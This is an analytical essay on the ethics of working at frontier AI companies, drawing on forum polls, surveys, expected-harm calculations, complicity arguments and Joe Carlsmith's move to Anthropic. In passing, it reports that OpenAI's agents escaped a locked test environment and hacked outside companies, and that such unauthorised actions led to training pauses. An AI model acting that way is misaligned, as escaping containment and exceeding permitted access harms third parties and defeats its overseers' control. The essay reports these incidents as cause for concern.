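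Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked EA Forum users to place themselves on a scale of what individuals may do. The scale ran from taking a capabilities job at one of the less safe companies to doing nothing except working on or donating to a pause in AI. Of the 27 people who voted, between 67 and 74 per cent thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role. About half of these, nine or ten people, accepted capabilities jobs, which is roughly a third of all voters. About 26 per cent thought it wrong to invest in AI, 15 per cent to pay for it and 7 per cent to use it at all.

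The forum's users were stricter about policy than about jobs. In a companion poll with 39 votes, 26 per cent wanted to pause AI now in some form, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build AGI, and only 5 per cent wanted to speed AI up, specifically at a safer American company. Denkenberger suggested that the wording might explain the difference, since the question about individuals asked what was permissible and the one about policy asked what would be best. People may also oppose an industry as a matter of policy without condemning those who work in it.

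About 30 people voted in a parallel LessWrong poll, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*. They agreed fairly strongly that safety jobs were acceptable at both the safer and the less safe companies, and that one could pay for AI but should not invest in it. No option for capabilities jobs had as much support. This might mean that rationalists are stricter than effective altruists, but the samples are too small and self-selected to show this, and the two polls used different voting methods. Most voters on both forums accepted safety jobs, so the rule against working at these companies in any role is not a norm on either.

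### Do they expect disapproval?

Unlike the two polls, a survey by the technology company AE Studio asked people to guess what others thought. About 125 alignment researchers completed it in spring 2024, and Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) describe it in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents rated their agreement with various statements on a five-point scale, then rated how far they thought the community as a whole believed each one. AE Studio ran a similar survey of about 250 effective altruists who worked on other problems.

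According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the alignment researchers surveyed generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. They also disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive goals. Yet they predicted that the community would see the two as incompatible, so they overestimated how strict their colleagues were.

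Social psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance. People privately hold much the same view, but each thinks the others hold a different one. Bicchieri uses it to explain how a norm can survive when most people dislike it. If nobody objects in public, everyone takes the others' compliance as a sign that they support it. Some alignment researchers may likewise have been avoiding useful projects for fear of criticism that few of their colleagues would have made, though AE Studio did not ask about that.

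The result applies only to alignment research that might advance capabilities as a side effect, which even Soares exempted. Researchers may still be right to expect disapproval for designing the next frontier model. More than 60 per cent of them supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio found its respondents mostly through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and most of the alignment researchers were under 30, so senior researchers at the companies may think differently.

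The effective altruists in the other survey had misjudged their own community too. They expected its average rating of AI risk as a promising cause to be 4.43 out of 5, but it was 3.84, and they generally considered global health and animal welfare more promising. People who don't put AI first have less reason to object to someone working at an AI company. If there is a norm, it probably belongs to the part of the movement that works on AI.

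Some members have met with disapproval. Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, described a party in the San Francisco Bay Area during an effective altruism conference. Someone there jokingly accused a friend of selling out by working at a large AI safety organisation that also advanced capabilities. At another party, a guest had "lambasted" Eevee for saying "I work on AI", although Eevee did not do cutting-edge work.

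Eevee proposed a norm in the opposite direction, under which effective altruists could criticise organisations but should not scrutinise one another's career choices unless asked. Eevee argued that outsiders seldom know why someone took a job, people dislike unsolicited advice, and nobody knows which approach to safety will work. The post scored −4. Many readers had taken it as a defence of capabilities researchers, and Eevee added a correction saying that it was about safety staff at the large companies. In the comments, Eevee wrote that choosing capabilities research when plenty of alternatives are available "seems morally wrong". Eevee therefore accepted the narrow rule against capabilities work and objected only to extending it to everyone at the companies.

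The most popular reply, with a score of 60, came from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. He thought a person's standing in the community should depend partly on their career, because most of their effect on the world would come from it. He knew of no career as harmful as cutting-edge capabilities work and would respect people less for doing it. He did not want them to be members in good standing unless they had a very good reason or contributed a great deal in some other way. But he also told readers not to pressure anyone with "some kind of implied social consensus". He was saying what he would do himself and inviting others to be equally frank. If enough influential people do the same, their listeners will expect disapproval whether or not there is a consensus.

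Other commenters defended the right to criticise without going as far as Habryka. One thought that effective altruists at these companies were often doing good, but found it absurd to keep quiet if they were endangering humanity. Another argued that telling people their work was harmful, and listening to how they answered, was a good way to test whether they were acting in good faith. This commenter wished more people had tried it with staff at FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The votes therefore show that readers wanted to be free to criticise one another's jobs, which is a weaker position than agreeing to punish people for them.

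Søren Elverlin added a contrary anecdote. At a party during an effective altruism conference, a developer from Anthropic told Elverlin that he put the chance of doom at 50 per cent and worked on capabilities. When Elverlin asked about safety, the developer didn't seem to have thought much about it. Someone who expected to lose standing for doing capabilities work would be unlikely to volunteer this to a stranger at such an event.

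### Greenblatt's doubt about the norm

In a LessWrong discussion of an Anthropic employee's account of being censured on the site, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, raised the question of whether a norm exists. He expected that treating people as morally reprehensible would be unproductive if no reasonably widespread norm forbade what they did. He saw no strong norm against speeding up a technology that you think has a serious chance of killing everyone, if you believe your own part in it is good for the world.

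Greenblatt did see strong norms against hiding that you are doing this, and against making the risk sound smaller than you believe it is. By these standards, company leaders break a norm unless they have been very frank about the danger, but ordinary employees mostly do not. He was tentative about this and acknowledged that people disagree about what the existing norms are.

Another participant thought this was backwards, because individuals have to keep track of whether people behave ethically when society fails to. The participant added that norms change partly because some people build places where they enforce better ones. They imagined someone in a society that tolerates lying who declares that they will not work with liars. That person would lose some opportunities, but might gather a network of unusually trustworthy people. Greenblatt replied that this sounded reasonable, because he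 had objected to treating people as reprehensible and had left open whether imposing social penalties on them might be useful.

Part of the disagreement is about which population to consider. Under Bicchieri's definition, a rule can be a norm in one group but not another. Greenblatt was asking whether a norm was widespread enough to justify moral condemnation, while the other participant was thinking of a small group that sets itself higher standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes a family of theories that treat norms as self-fulfilling expectations, in which people behave as they expect others to behave and so confirm the expectation. A small group can start this cycle more easily than a large one because its members can see whether the others follow the rule.

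In the AI safety community as a whole, the narrow rule against capabilities work looks more like a common moral opinion than an established social norm. Many members think the work is harmful and some expect criticism for doing it, but they can all see that many of their friends do it anyway. Within smaller circles that share Habryka's or Soares's views, the rule may well be a norm.

Some people are trying to extend the norm. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says its author always answers "No" when engineers ask whether they should work at a frontier company. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* read it as saying that nobody should work for one. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* complains that too many rationalists and effective altruists still see AI developers as part of their own tribe. This complaint implies that its author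 did not think the community already shunned these developers.

The evidence is better for the norm of honesty that Greenblatt described. In the argument over Eevee's post, Habryka said that he judged people more harshly if they did capabilities work and called it safety. Like the Ik who repaired their roofs at night, people who relabel their work this way avoid the rule by changing what situation they appear to be in. A similar concern surfaced after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Several statements in a LessWrong poll, *Vote on Anthropic Topics to Discuss*, were about whether Anthropic or its staff had given people the impression that the company would not meaningfully push the frontier. One commenter noted that the statement "Deploying Claude 3 increased AI risk" had drawn a lot of disagreement. Another wished that people would spend less time on whether Anthropic had said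 something misleading and more on how the community could deal with the company without having to trust it.

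## The argument that one should not speed up AI

A person can think capabilities work is wrong whether or not their friends would object to it. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI safe.
2. Capabilities work brings very powerful AI sooner.
3. Having less time to prepare makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. When one person refuses to do the work, a replacement does not fully cancel the effect.
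5. So people who want to prevent a catastrophe should refuse.

Even if the first four statements are true, they show only that the work adds some risk. The conclusion also requires that the person could not do enough good in the job to outweigh that risk, for instance by making the company safer from inside.

### Whether anyone can make powerful AI safe

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They saw "a real risk" that capabilities would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. A signatory at Google DeepMind wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet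 test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Researchers may still solve alignment in time. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours survey described people, some of them close to effective altruism, who see alignment as mainly an engineering problem and expect more advanced models to allow better experiments on it. Expert 3 agreed that some alignment work will become much easier once researchers have an AGI to study, but thought humanity too badly coordinated to stop the most mistakenly optimistic developers from going ahead. If ten teams build powerful AI and nine realise their systems are unsafe, the tenth can still cause a catastrophe.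 Good intentions would not be enough, because a team also has to notice when its own system would turn out unfriendly, which Expert 3 considered much harder than trying to align it.

### Whether capabilities work brings it sooner

Even if most jobs at a frontier AI company help it move faster, they may slow its rivals, because the companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this, but adds that faster progress at one company can also push its rivals to race and can reach them through leaks and publications.

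Competition probably cancels the effect more for some kinds of work than for others. A salesperson who wins a customer from a rival company may hardly change the total money going into AI, but if a researcher finds a cheaper way to train models, every company can eventually use it.

### Whether more time makes AI safer

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), gives the basic case for delay, which is that safety research takes time. If developers don't have enough time before each new generation of AI, they may build something that destroys humanity. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, but points out that how long they have to do it will still matter. Anthropic, his employer, wrote in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause development so that alignment research could keep up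 (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

Expert 3 argued that some problems need years of work in sequence, so extra researchers cannot make up for lost time. Suppose that humanity would survive for five years after inventing AGI, and that a certain alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and ten years with one. If progress is steady, researchers can do half the work in the five years with AGI, so they need ten years beforehand to do the other half. If capabilities work brings AGI in eight years, a tenth of the work will be unfinished when the five years end.

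Nate Soares made the same point with a larger example in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposed that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can divide up 900 of these, but the other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because those four problems won't be solved in time, even if the work that speeds it up also completes the other 900 person-years. Soares expected that observing how models behave would be easy to divide up, and that finding the right concepts would be slow. He thought some fields advance only when a new generation grows up with better ideas than its teachers had.

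Nobody has shown that alignment contains problems like these. Much of the argument rests on comparisons with discoveries such as general relativity. An AI that thinks much faster than a person might also get through a long sequence of steps in far less time. Better organisation could help as well. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing it up and combining the results, and mentions teams of AI agents as a way to use more effort at once. Alignment research could benefit as much as capabilities research.

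Delay also has a price, because safe superintelligence might cure the diseases that people are dying of now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

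(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This compares launching now with never launching at all. When Bostrom let the risk fall over time, waiting often became worthwhile, but the best delay was usually less than ten years. He also left future generations out of the calculation.

Carlsmith thinks they should count for a great deal. In his version, a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than the risk people face from everything else in that year. He puts a living person's average chance of dying at about 0.75 per cent a year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 per cent. A year of delay therefore has to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for the first few years,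 though perhaps not for decades. Someone who agrees can oppose speeding up AI now without wanting to ban superintelligence permanently.

### Whether delay stores up faster progress

If AI researchers hold back while chip makers keep producing more and better chips, whoever builds the dangerous system can suddenly run it on far more computing power. People call this a hardware overhang. 80,000 Hours notes that it would leave less time to study and adapt to almost-general systems. Expert 6 had the same concern about a late jump in spending.

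Whether this outweighs the benefit of delay depends on how much time is gained later and how useful that time is. Suppose that advancing AI by a year today removes a year of preparation now but makes the later, more dangerous period six months longer. If time in that period is twice as valuable, because researchers can study more realistic systems, the two effects cancel out. One commenter on Soares's note guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future. On this view, capabilities work might help if it spread progress out more evenly. Bostrom likewise found that under many assumptions it was best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

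The overhang argument does not support people who enlarge the overhang. OpenAI has argued that developing and releasing AI early gives society more time to adapt, but 80,000 Hours thinks Altman's pursuit of huge investments in computing power undermines this. The overhang argument also gets weaker as the danger approaches. "Pacing the Frontier" says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, this may already be the later period when time is more valuable, and speeding up now would use up the time that speeding up earlier was meant to save.

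Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or to the military, and governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the rules. Most of these dangers come from a pause that governments impose, but an engineer can turn down a job without any government enforcement.

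### Whether a careful company should lead

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world. One is to build a safer machine first, and the other is to try to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. People who join a company they trust usually have the first response in mind. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, they want it to be a developer that takes the danger seriously.

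Carlsmith shows when this reasoning works, using a simple model of two rival countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent. When the rival is certain to rush, you have good reason to rush too. But suppose the risk would fall to 10 per cent if both countries held back. If the rival is willing to do that, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and being first is unlikely to justify that increase.

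Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, so a belief that the other side will defect can be self-fulfilling. Carlsmith admits that real races can be worse than either game. A developer who doesn't believe in the danger will rush no matter what others do, and a democracy that slows down alone may lose its lead to an authoritarian state.

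A lead is useful for safety only if the company eventually uses it to slow down, and it can slow down only for as long as the lead lasts. Supporting a careful company therefore requires confidence that it is more careful than its rivals, can get far enough ahead, and will accept the commercial cost of stopping. Expert 9 had no such confidence and called people who speed up "friendly" developers "extremely irresponsible". 80,000 Hours was more open to the idea, but only for someone who thinks a particularly responsible company exists.

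### Whether someone else would do it anyway

People often confuse the claim that one person's contribution is tiny with the claim that somebody else would make the same contribution. Expert 8 made the first claim by comparing one person with the 6,000 authors at NeurIPS. One more person would increase that total by about 0.017 per cent, even if nobody could replace them. Expert 8 also believed that losing some time now would reduce safety only slightly.

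Replaceability is the idea that if one person turns down a job, someone else will do much of the same work. In its early years, 80,000 Hours helped to popularise the idea with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would have performed many of them, so the first one saves fewer than 100 additional lives. But in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours warned that people were misusing this argument to ignore the direct harm of jobs they wanted for other reasons, such as earning money to donate.

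80,000 Hours' later review of AI companies gives several reasons why refusing a job at one can still matter. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate would, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit increases the total amount of work done. And even if someone else would certainly do the work, the review sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing something you believe to be harmful.

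The effect of refusing a job at an AI company depends partly on how the company hires. If it has a fixed number of posts, a refusal mostly means that it employs someone slightly worse instead. If it hires everyone who meets a certain standard, it ends up with one fewer employee. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, calls the second practice "threshold hiring" and argues that even many employers who don't use it will hire more people when more talent is available. A replacement may also leave a job at another AI company, which then has to find someone too. Kuhn thinks hiring is so opaque that an outsider can rarely work out the full effect of a refusal, which is a reason not to assume that it is zero.

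### An illustrative calculation

Soares's *Request* (2023) says that pushing the AI frontier "contributes significantly in expectation" to the destruction of everything he loves. Nobody knows the numbers that determine how much one researcher contributes, but an example with made-up numbers can show which assumptions matter most.

Suppose that very powerful AI is five years away, that 5,000 equally productive researchers are advancing the frontier, and that one of them does so for all five years. Suppose also that 1 per cent more researchers make progress 0.5 per cent faster (an elasticity of 0.5), that each year of delay cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people.

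One researcher is 0.02 per cent of the workforce and speeds up progress by 0.01 per cent. Over five years, this brings powerful AI forward by about 0.18 days, or a little over four hours. In general,

added risk = (1 ÷ *N*) × *e* × *T* × *r* × (1 − *s*)

where *N* is the number of researchers, *e* the elasticity, *T* the number of years, *r* the reduction in risk from a year of delay, and *s* the share of the person's effect that a replacement would have had anyway. With no replacement, the added risk is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying it by 8 billion gives 80,000 expected deaths. The researcher will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, but has a very small chance of tipping the balance for everyone.

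| Change to the assumptions | Effect on the risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 higher | 80,000 |
| A replacement would have 90% of the effect | 1 in 1,000,000 higher | 8,000 |
| The researcher is ten times as productive as average | About 1 in 10,000 higher | About 800,000 |
| 60% chance that a year of delay cuts the risk by 2 points, 40% that it adds 2 points | 1 in 500,000 higher | 16,000 |
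| A year of delay certainly adds 2 points | 1 in 100,000 lower | 80,000 fewer |

Replaceability weakens the argument less than one might expect. Even at 90 per cent replaceability, 8,000 expected deaths would be far too many for any ordinary job. Whether delay raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe matters more, because if delay raises it, the same researcher saves lives by speeding AI up. The claim that an overhang or a reckless rival makes delay harmful is therefore a better reply to the argument than the claim that someone else would do the same work.

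The number of researchers is also uncertain. Mowshowitz quotes a LinkedIn count of about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. If all of them contributed equally, each would account for roughly 15,000 expected deaths, but many have little to do with building models. The best researchers would account for far more than the average if talent is as concentrated as Expert 9 believed.

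The calculation leaves out the deaths that delay could allow. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a delay of 0.18 days would allow up to 31,000 deaths, if safe superintelligence would have ended those deaths at once. Under the original assumptions, refusing would still prevent more expected deaths than it allowed. But if a year of delay cut the risk by only half a percentage point, refusing would prevent 20,000 expected deaths and could allow more than that, unless future generations are also counted.

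It also leaves out whatever good the researcher might do. Someone who learned enough in a capabilities job to later reduce the risk by 1 in 50,000 would more than make up for the harm, and Expert 10 thought such trades were often possible. The harm and the benefit are both multiplied by the same population, so the figure of 80,000 deaths can't settle the question without an estimate of the benefit.

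AI's growing share of the research complicates the estimate further. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI makes every researcher eight times as productive, each is still one of 5,000 and the speed-up is still 0.01 per cent. If AI systems do nine-tenths of the research without needing this person, the person's share falls to a tenth of what it was, and the expected deaths fall to 8,000. But a person who improves the AI systems that do the research speeds up everything those systems do, and could have much more influence than any researcher had before.

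Automation could also shorten the time left. If two years remained instead of five, a speed-up of 0.01 per cent would add 32,000 expected deaths, or more if each day of delay is worth more when less time remains.

### Complicity

Some people would refuse the job even if they were sure that someone else would do it equally well. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and do the research faster. Someone who judges actions only by their results should tell George to accept. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just one more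 item to add up. Carlsmith mentions a related reason for a developer to drop out of the AI race, which is that it finds it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another developer will do so anyway.

Other philosophers have asked how a person can be to blame for a share of harm too small to notice. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every villager. The villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm, however small. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) goes further, arguing that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.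 Having four hours less to prepare for superintelligence is, like the theft of a single bean, a loss too small to notice on its own.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, however little difference each of them makes. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which would have destroyed the city even if any one of the airmen had not taken part. By this standard, a researcher who chose to take part in a company's work is accountable for what the company does, even if it could have replaced them.

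But the Dresden crews meant to bomb the city, whereas AI companies want to avoid a catastrophe. AI researchers are more like engineers who help an airline fly planes they think have a one in ten chance of crashing, with passengers who never agreed to the risk. To call the researchers complicit, one must first show that developing AI under present conditions is wrong. Someone who thinks a careful company makes the world safer will deny this. The complicity argument therefore doesn't require settling the dispute about replaceability, but it does require settling the one about delay.

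Complicity can also spread widely, since customers, shareholders and chip makers all contribute. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree that depends on how bad the wrong is, what contributors know, how much they contribute and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. On this account, a researcher who designs frontier models bears much more responsibility than a subscriber, and a researcher who believes AI may kill everyone is more complicit than a colleague who has never thought about the risk. The colleague may still be at fault for not thinking about it. This difference in complicity helps explain why people in the AI safety community judge their own members more harshly than they judge other engineers.

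Expert 5 called some conduct unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being", and compared AI developers to companies that pull an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of making a profit. Expert 5 told people to make sure their work doesn't contribute to humanity's destruction, "or don't work". Expert 5 described publishing advances and drawing more people into the field as burning the "capabilities commons". A commons is a shared resource that each user can gain by exploiting, even though everyone loses if they all do it. Expert 5 also warned against "paper-thin excuses" about distant benefits to alignment.

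### Refusal as an example to others

A refusal may also make it easier for other people to refuse. Bicchieri's conditional followers, who will follow a rule if enough others do, need someone to go first. Expert 3 thought doing capabilities work undermines "the positive cultural effect" of conscientious people all declining it until alignment is in better shape. Carlsmith notes that a developer might drop out of the race because it hopes everyone in its position would do the same, even if it doesn't expect them to.

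If each refusal leads on average to *m* further refusals, and each of those has the same effect, the total number of refusals, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − *m*) for any *m* below 1. An *m* of 0.5 therefore doubles the effect of the first refusal, and an *m* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Nobody has measured *m*. It could be negative if people outside the community find the refusal sanctimonious and become keener to take the jobs.

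Replaceability matters less when many people refuse together. A company can usually replace one engineer, but it would struggle to replace 500 at once. Under the assumptions of the original calculation, losing 500 of the 5,000 researchers would slow progress by about 5 per cent, or three months over five years, and reduce the risk of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, which corresponds to 40 million fewer expected deaths. Each of the 500 could still be right that the company would have replaced them if they had been the only one to leave.

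"Pacing the Frontier" shows that enough people are concerned for something like this to be conceivable. Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, almost 10 per cent of the company's staff as estimated from LinkedIn. But they asked governments to make a coordinated slowdown possible, and signing did not require them to stop work. Someone who resigns or refuses an offer gives up much more than someone who signs, which is better evidence that they mean what they say. But this influences others only if they hear about it, and someone who quietly turns down an offer has no effect beyond the few hours of delay they cause themselves.

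## The argument for joining a company to make it safer

Many people accept most of the case against speeding up AI and still take jobs at the companies that do it. Some think their employer does more harm than good. To justify this, they need to believe that their presence reduces the danger by more than their work adds to it, and by more than they could reduce it anywhere else. They usually hope to do this through access to the best models, influence over what the company does, skills they can use later, or being there when the company makes an important decision.

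### What people can do from inside

Access is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that academic computer science was "not structured to support that".

Also, only the company can change its own product. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until early 2026, counted defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism among his achievements, along with "actually putting those defences into production". A university researcher might have invented such a defence but could not have installed it. Sharma's list is good evidence that work done inside a company reaches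 users, though not of how much danger that work removed.

Joe Carlsmith is the clearest example of someone gaining influence over policy by joining a company. He was due to start at Anthropic in mid-November 2025. About two months later, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, lists Carlsmith as one of two lead authors. Hardly anyone outside the company could have had that much say. But colleagues may have settled much of the text before he arrived, and the constitution covers Anthropic's main production models but not necessarily every model it uses internally.

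Skills are useful wherever a person goes next, which is a drawback when they take them to a competitor, as the Amodeis did when they left OpenAI. A job at a frontier company also makes a person's warnings more newsworthy. When Hubinger and Marks backed a departing colleague's warning in September 2026, Nolan treated their support as what set this resignation apart from earlier ones. Marks added that more senior employees were more worried, which an outsider could not have known.

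Being present at a decisive moment has had mixed results. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The outcome was better in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Nolan attributes this partly to the concerns behind the employees' July letter. The companies also had other reasons, since their agents' actions had just embarrassed them in public, and OpenAI was training a more powerful model by the end of August. Employees can apparently help bring about a short pause when an incident has already caused alarm, but there is much less evidence that they can stop a company from building a model it wants to build.

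### Carlsmith's reasons

Carlsmith had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit percentage chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future, and he thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thought no company had an adequate plan. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, and he had become more pessimistic after a year of working out its details. He did not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence could justify the risk of building it with present knowledge.

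He took the job even though he thinks a wiser world would forbid every company to build superintelligence for now. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because he thinks Anthropic should not necessarily shut down while others carry on. Some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so they would not join even a coordinated halt, and Anthropic's departure would not persuade them to stop.

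Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier company can do alignment research on the newest models and publish it, show the public how models misbehave, set standards for the industry, and lobby for regulation or a pause. Carlsmith considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and thinks they outweigh its contribution to the AI race. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

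Carlsmith might still work at Anthropic even if he turned out to be wrong about the company. By default, a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm, but a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he thinks are more harmful than Anthropic, and it seems to him that they are right to be there.

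Carlsmith raised an objection to the job itself, which is that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey specifications like Claude's constitution, however well written. He replied that an obedient model could still cause a catastrophe if its instructions were bad, as in the story of King Midas. Models can also obey partially, and the content of a specification may affect how reliably a model follows it. He also expected to learn a lot, after years of writing about AI companies from a distance.

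### How well the reasoning holds up

On the EA Forum, Greg Colbourn said Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and accused him of using strained reasoning to defend a decision he knew was wrong. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answered that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about how strong the objections and replies were. Chappell was right that there is no inconsistency, because a person can think that nobody should be running a dangerous factory and still take a job as its safety inspector.

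Colbourn also objected, more persuasively, that Carlsmith had not discussed working against the companies, for example as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Carlsmith had said that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he declined to give the details. His argument therefore leaves out the most important comparison. If he could reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000 at Anthropic and by 1 in 5,000 as a government adviser, he should go to the government.

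The case for Anthropic as a whole depends on what would have happened without it. Carlsmith noted that this requires imagining what all its staff would be doing instead, and that the company may already employ too many of the community's safety researchers. Concentrating them in one place could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise Anthropic. He mostly accepted that he was making this problem worse by joining.

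Carlsmith was wary of any story in which Anthropic cripples its business to do the good things on this list. But supporting a strict pause or dropping out of the race could do that, and these are among the actions that would matter most if the danger is as great as he believes. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would do so if that time came. Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make dropping out a good idea, since the post had not named any.

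Carlsmith was more definite about when he would leave. He would treat being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to go, and if he came to think the job was a mistake, he hoped to "simply admit that I messed up". This makes joining look like a fairly low-risk experiment, provided that the person who joins has not changed too much by the time they judge the results.

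### Value drift

Value drift is a change in someone's views or priorities caused by their surroundings and incentives rather than by good arguments. Ishual and Bagiński (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, describe how it might happen at an AI company. Someone joins with ambitious plans to improve the company. Each time they have to choose between objecting and carrying on, carrying on looks sensible because objecting would lose them influence. Eventually their plan is only to keep the job so that somebody worse doesn't take it. Ishual and Bagiński suggest that applicants ask themselves how surprised they would be to end up either regretting the job or getting along quietly and pushing for less than they had intended.

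Carlsmith had some protection against value drift. He had published his main views before he joined, so anyone, including him, could compare his later views with them, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with Anthropic. But he refused to promise that his views would never move towards those of his colleagues, because his colleagues might be right. That is reasonable, but it also makes value drift hard to detect, because being worn down by one's surroundings can feel much like learning from well-informed colleagues.

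A safety researcher's work can also drift towards product work without a change of team, because well-behaved models sell better. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Ishual and Bagiński's post that much of the training after a model's initial training aims to get it to do what people want. Most of the people doing this training aren't thinking much about the dangers of AGI, but a company could easily present their work to politicians as alignment. Staff sometimes move in the other direction. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), Anthropic recently reassigned a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

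### Pay and equity

Frontier companies pay much of a researcher's salary in equity, or shares in the company. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader named Adam asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting it. Adam thought that someone helping to judge whether Claude was safe should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose a fortune by finding that it wasn't. He doubted the danger would ever be obvious in a particular case, and thought even honourable people rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

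Another commenter tried to estimate how much money was involved. Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, while Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest-paid employee had earned about $184,000 in 2023. The commenter had treated the second figure as a ceiling on Carlsmith's old salary, but withdrew that claim because Open Philanthropy also employed people through a company that did not publish its pay. Carlsmith's new job may also have been on a different pay scale from the engineers'. Neither figure can therefore be taken as his salary, but the gap gives some idea of what people in his position might be turning down.

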